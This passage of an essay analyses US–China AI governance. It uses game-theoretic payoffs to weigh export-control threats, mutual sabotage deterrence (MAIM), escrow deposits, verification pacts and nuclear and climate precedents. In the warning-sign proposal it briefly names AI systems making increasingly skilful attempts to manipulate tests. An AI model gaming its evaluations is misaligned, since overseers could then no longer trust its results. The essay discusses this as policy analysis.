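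For the same reason, China might doubt that the United States would stop throttling once China complied. Suppose throttling raised the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 90 percent even when both held back. The leader would then get 92 instead of 84, and the follower 28 instead of 36. A follower that expected throttling whether or not it complied would do slightly better by racing (29) than by complying (28). The threat therefore works only if the United States also makes a believable promise to lift the controls once China complies.

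Second place also has to be bearable. In an earlier essay that LawAI republished, Goldstein and Salib wrote that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out, and proposed that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI lab. In RAND's model, the gap between the first and second prizes makes racing worthwhile, and a shared lab would narrow that gap.

Goldstein and Salib's plan requires controls that hurt China and a government willing to trade them away, and the United States may not have that leverage. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on 2 December, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and computing power, and considers a middle path more likely. Bessent said in the interview that AsiaOne covered that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. If China builds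 its own supply, the controls will give the United States less leverage.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a harsher threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power could disable a rival's bid for sole dominance, so neither would attempt one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible attacks, from hacking and corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to make this ladder of escalation clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They cite the ABM Treaty as a case of rivals deliberately staying vulnerable to each other.

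In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, suppose that successful sabotage restores equal chances of winning but leaves the shared danger in place. The threat of sabotage then removes the temptation to race alone if sabotage succeeds more than 37.5 percent of the time. But the other side must also be willing to carry out the threat. If sabotage succeeds half the time, attacking a lone racer raises the other side's expected payoff by 8. If each attack also brings a 5 percent chance of a war that would lower its payoff by 200, the expected loss of 10 exceeds that gain, and the threat is not believable.

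The main objection, from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. A government that does not expect sabotage will not slow down to avoid it, and may treat it as an act of war. They also expect such deterrence to be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. They acknowledge that a race without deterrence also risks escalation.

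The threat of sabotage does not remove the need for monitoring either. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability requires each side to see enough of the other's projects and to have the means to disrupt them. In an assurance game, preparing for sabotage could do harm, because a rival may not be able to tell whether a state spying on its data centres wants to enforce restraint or to win.

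### Making the other side less afraid

A believable American promise not to threaten other nations' survival, or "trample" them, as Patell and Guest put it, would make second place less frightening. If the promise raised the value of second place from 20 to 40, the required confidence would fall from 64 to 48 percent in the example with a shared loss of 25. With a shared loss of 10, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

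But the gains from breaking the promise could far exceed any penalty that seems large today. Leaders may also change, or want different things once they have overwhelming power. Patell and Guest show that making a large sacrifice as a gesture does not solve the problem if the sacrifice is the same whatever the state does later. A state that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would make the same sacrifice.

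A public promise is useful because breaking it damages a state's reputation. But a dominant state might not care what others think, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

Patell and Guest see more promise in deposits, although these have little precedent. The United States would put assets in escrow, recover them if it kept its word and forfeit them if it did not. Deposits could also discourage racing. Suppose each country in RAND's prisoner's dilemma deposited 10 and would forfeit it to its rival by racing. Racing alone would then be worth 56 and holding back alone 44, which would make this an assurance game with a required confidence of 60 percent. With deposits above 16, each country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did. But deposits would not be enough if a decisive lead were worth far more than anything a country could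 deposit.

They also consider ways to make trampling impossible, such as building AI systems that refuse to help with it. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and adversaries would have to verify that every known system had this limit and that no secret systems existed.

Partial reassurance may still prevent an attack. Suppose an adversary sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 percent chance that it would then trample others. The adversary would put the overall danger at 10 percent. If it would attack only when the danger was above 8 percent, lowering the last estimate from 40 to 30 percent would prevent the attack by reducing the danger to 7.5 percent.

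### A pact that does not depend on trust

Wagman's September proposal for a pact without trust combines detection and penalties. The United States and China would have to agree only on which catastrophes they both want to avoid, not on values, surveillance or military uses of AI. They would choose early warning signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual jumps in computing use. If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

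Wagman considers perfect verification impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences severe enough that compliance is rational. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, a country gains 6 by cheating on a rival that complies. To deter this, the penalty has to be more than 12 if inspectors catch half of all cheating, or more than 24 if they catch a quarter. In the assurance game, the same country loses 9 by cheating even if nobody catches it. A pact with both detection and penalties could therefore work in either game, which is useful to governments that do not know which one they are in.

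The warning signs would make violations easier to recognize, but they would not show where the real danger begins. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups agreed on targets and then missed them when they did not know where the threshold was. A government that thought the danger was still far away might likewise ignore a warning sign.

In May, Wagman (2026) suggested in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that the penalties could come from an AI version of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The FATF sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and has experts review how well countries meet them. More than 120 countries have adopted its framework for cryptocurrency, which Wagman helped to shape. In the AI version, compliance would bring market access and non-compliance would bring escalating penalties.

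This resembles a climate club and probably has the same weakness, because there is a limit to how much trade members can withhold. A country willing to slow its AI development to keep access to foreign markets might still refuse to give up a decisive lead. The FATF model is therefore better suited to setting common standards for many countries and companies than to getting the two leaders to halt.

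### How far the nuclear comparison can help

Wagman rejects nuclear arms control as a model because governments developed nuclear weapons at identifiable sites, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world. Hatz found this objection in the 43 works reviewed, along with the objections that AI is mostly software, that it changes quickly, and that there is no agreement about its dangers comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima. Many of the works also doubt that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, could succeed.

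The works apply nuclear history to four subjects: the early control of a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a country. Hatz's main finding is that much of this work does not require AI to be very similar to nuclear technology. Theories of deterrence help researchers describe a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. Failures such as the Baruch Plan are warnings. Because governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, equally ambitious proposals for AI are easier to discuss.

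The strongest argument against the comparison appears in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). It describes the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium and few countries can supply them. AI has no such ingredient. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Anyone can also copy a trained model. In addition, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. The article recommends building instead on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

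The argument is convincing about permanently stopping the spread of AI. It is weaker against an agreement between two rivals to limit what both are building, because neither needs a monopoly on any ingredient to do that. The article also accepts that superintelligence might bring a lasting first-mover advantage, but calls this unproven. If AI's value continues to grow only gradually, the first-mover advantage will be smaller and breakout less frightening, which would make restraint easier to agree on.

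### Restraint between the two leading states

Arms control is the better template for this task because there are two main parties and each would accept limits in exchange for the other's. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed such an agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people kept access to safe current AI applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two governments do not trust each other. This is the right emphasis in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement would also need penalties.

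The template fails if a short lead is decisive, as Aschenbrenner fears, and it is also harder to apply to unequal rivals. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the lesson of the Baruch Plan is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Goldstein and Salib's claim that China will refuse permanent second place fits this lesson.

China raised a similar point before the September talks. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a post from China's state broadcaster asked the United States to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and to show that any rules would bind American companies too. The think tank suggests that the two governments start with a narrow definition of such threats. It also quotes Bessent, who said on 8 September that America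 could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". An offer of verified restraint from China would help show whether that was the real reason.

The climate template adds little while only two countries matter. It becomes more useful once other developers approach the frontier and the two leaders need a way to make them join.

### Stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial model for this task because, as in Root's final model, two rivals can compete and still want to keep dangerous technology from everyone else. After the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

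But the treaty relied on control of nuclear materials, and nearly all of China's models have weights that anyone can download and nobody can then take back. American policy has the same gap. In June the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, though it later lifted the restriction on the less capable one. Its framework for frontier models, however, exempts Chinese open-weight models, according to the Center for American Progress.

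MacCarthy and Schonander advise against using safety talks to press China on open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They would also keep export controls out of the talks. Leaving both out may keep the talks going, but these two policies have the most influence on how AI spreads. To strengthen the weakest link, the United States would probably have to offer something in return, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology. Several works in Hatz's review propose a similar exchange for AI, in which countries that accept limits share in its benefits. Such an exchange works against terrorists and small states only if both leading powers enforce it.

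The climate template fits frontier AI less well. A country outside a climate treaty still helps if it cuts some of its emissions, but once one developer has published a dangerous model, the other developers' caution achieves little.

### Safety research

Safety research doesn't need an agreement modeled on arms control or climate policy when a few companies or governments can pay for it. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to declare jointly that research on alignment and on controlling AI models is a public good that both should publish. It adds that America might gain from publishing some of this work even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use it to make their models safer. If the United States followed arms control logic and withheld a safety method until China offered one in return, Chinese systems would stay more dangerous for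 Americans too. Methods that also make AI more capable are an exception, and governments could include them in negotiations on restraint.

The climate template fits better for work that requires many contributions, such as reporting accidents. Companies are tempted to free-ride. Disclosing a failure may also reveal weaknesses to attackers, as Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). Public funding for research would not remove either problem. Reporting needs either rules that apply to all companies, so that honest ones do not suffer alone, or protection for those that report.

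### Shared risk assessment

Governments can exchange methods for testing AI without bargaining over them. MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese experts to compare how they test for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and faulty code in critical infrastructure, without either country making its precautions conditional on the other's. This treats testing as a harmony game, in which each government gains by finding dangers in its own country's systems. Their precedent is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each leader favoured this for his own reasons, so neither had to pressure the other to agree.

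*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), finds that governments with very different rules already want models tested for the same four dangers before release. China, California and New York also want developers to report serious incidents quickly.

Even modest exchanges can fail. The United States sent technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, but China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. An arms control format could make this worse by turning test results into bargaining chips.

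The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for all governments, is a more useful precedent from climate policy. In July 2026, the United Nations held a dialogue on AI in Geneva, the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A universal forum can suit assessment because no country has to give up a lead to take part. But scientists in many countries can measure the atmosphere for themselves, while a few companies hold most of the evidence about the newest AI systems. A worldwide AI panel would depend on what those companies and their governments agreed to share.

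Shared evidence could also change which game the two countries are in. In the earlier example, the United States put the shared loss at 25, China put it at 10, and both raced. If a joint assessment persuaded China that 25 was right, both countries would be in an assurance game, and inspectors might be enough to sustain restraint. If it persuaded the United States that 10 was right, both would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and any agreement would need penalties as well as inspectors.
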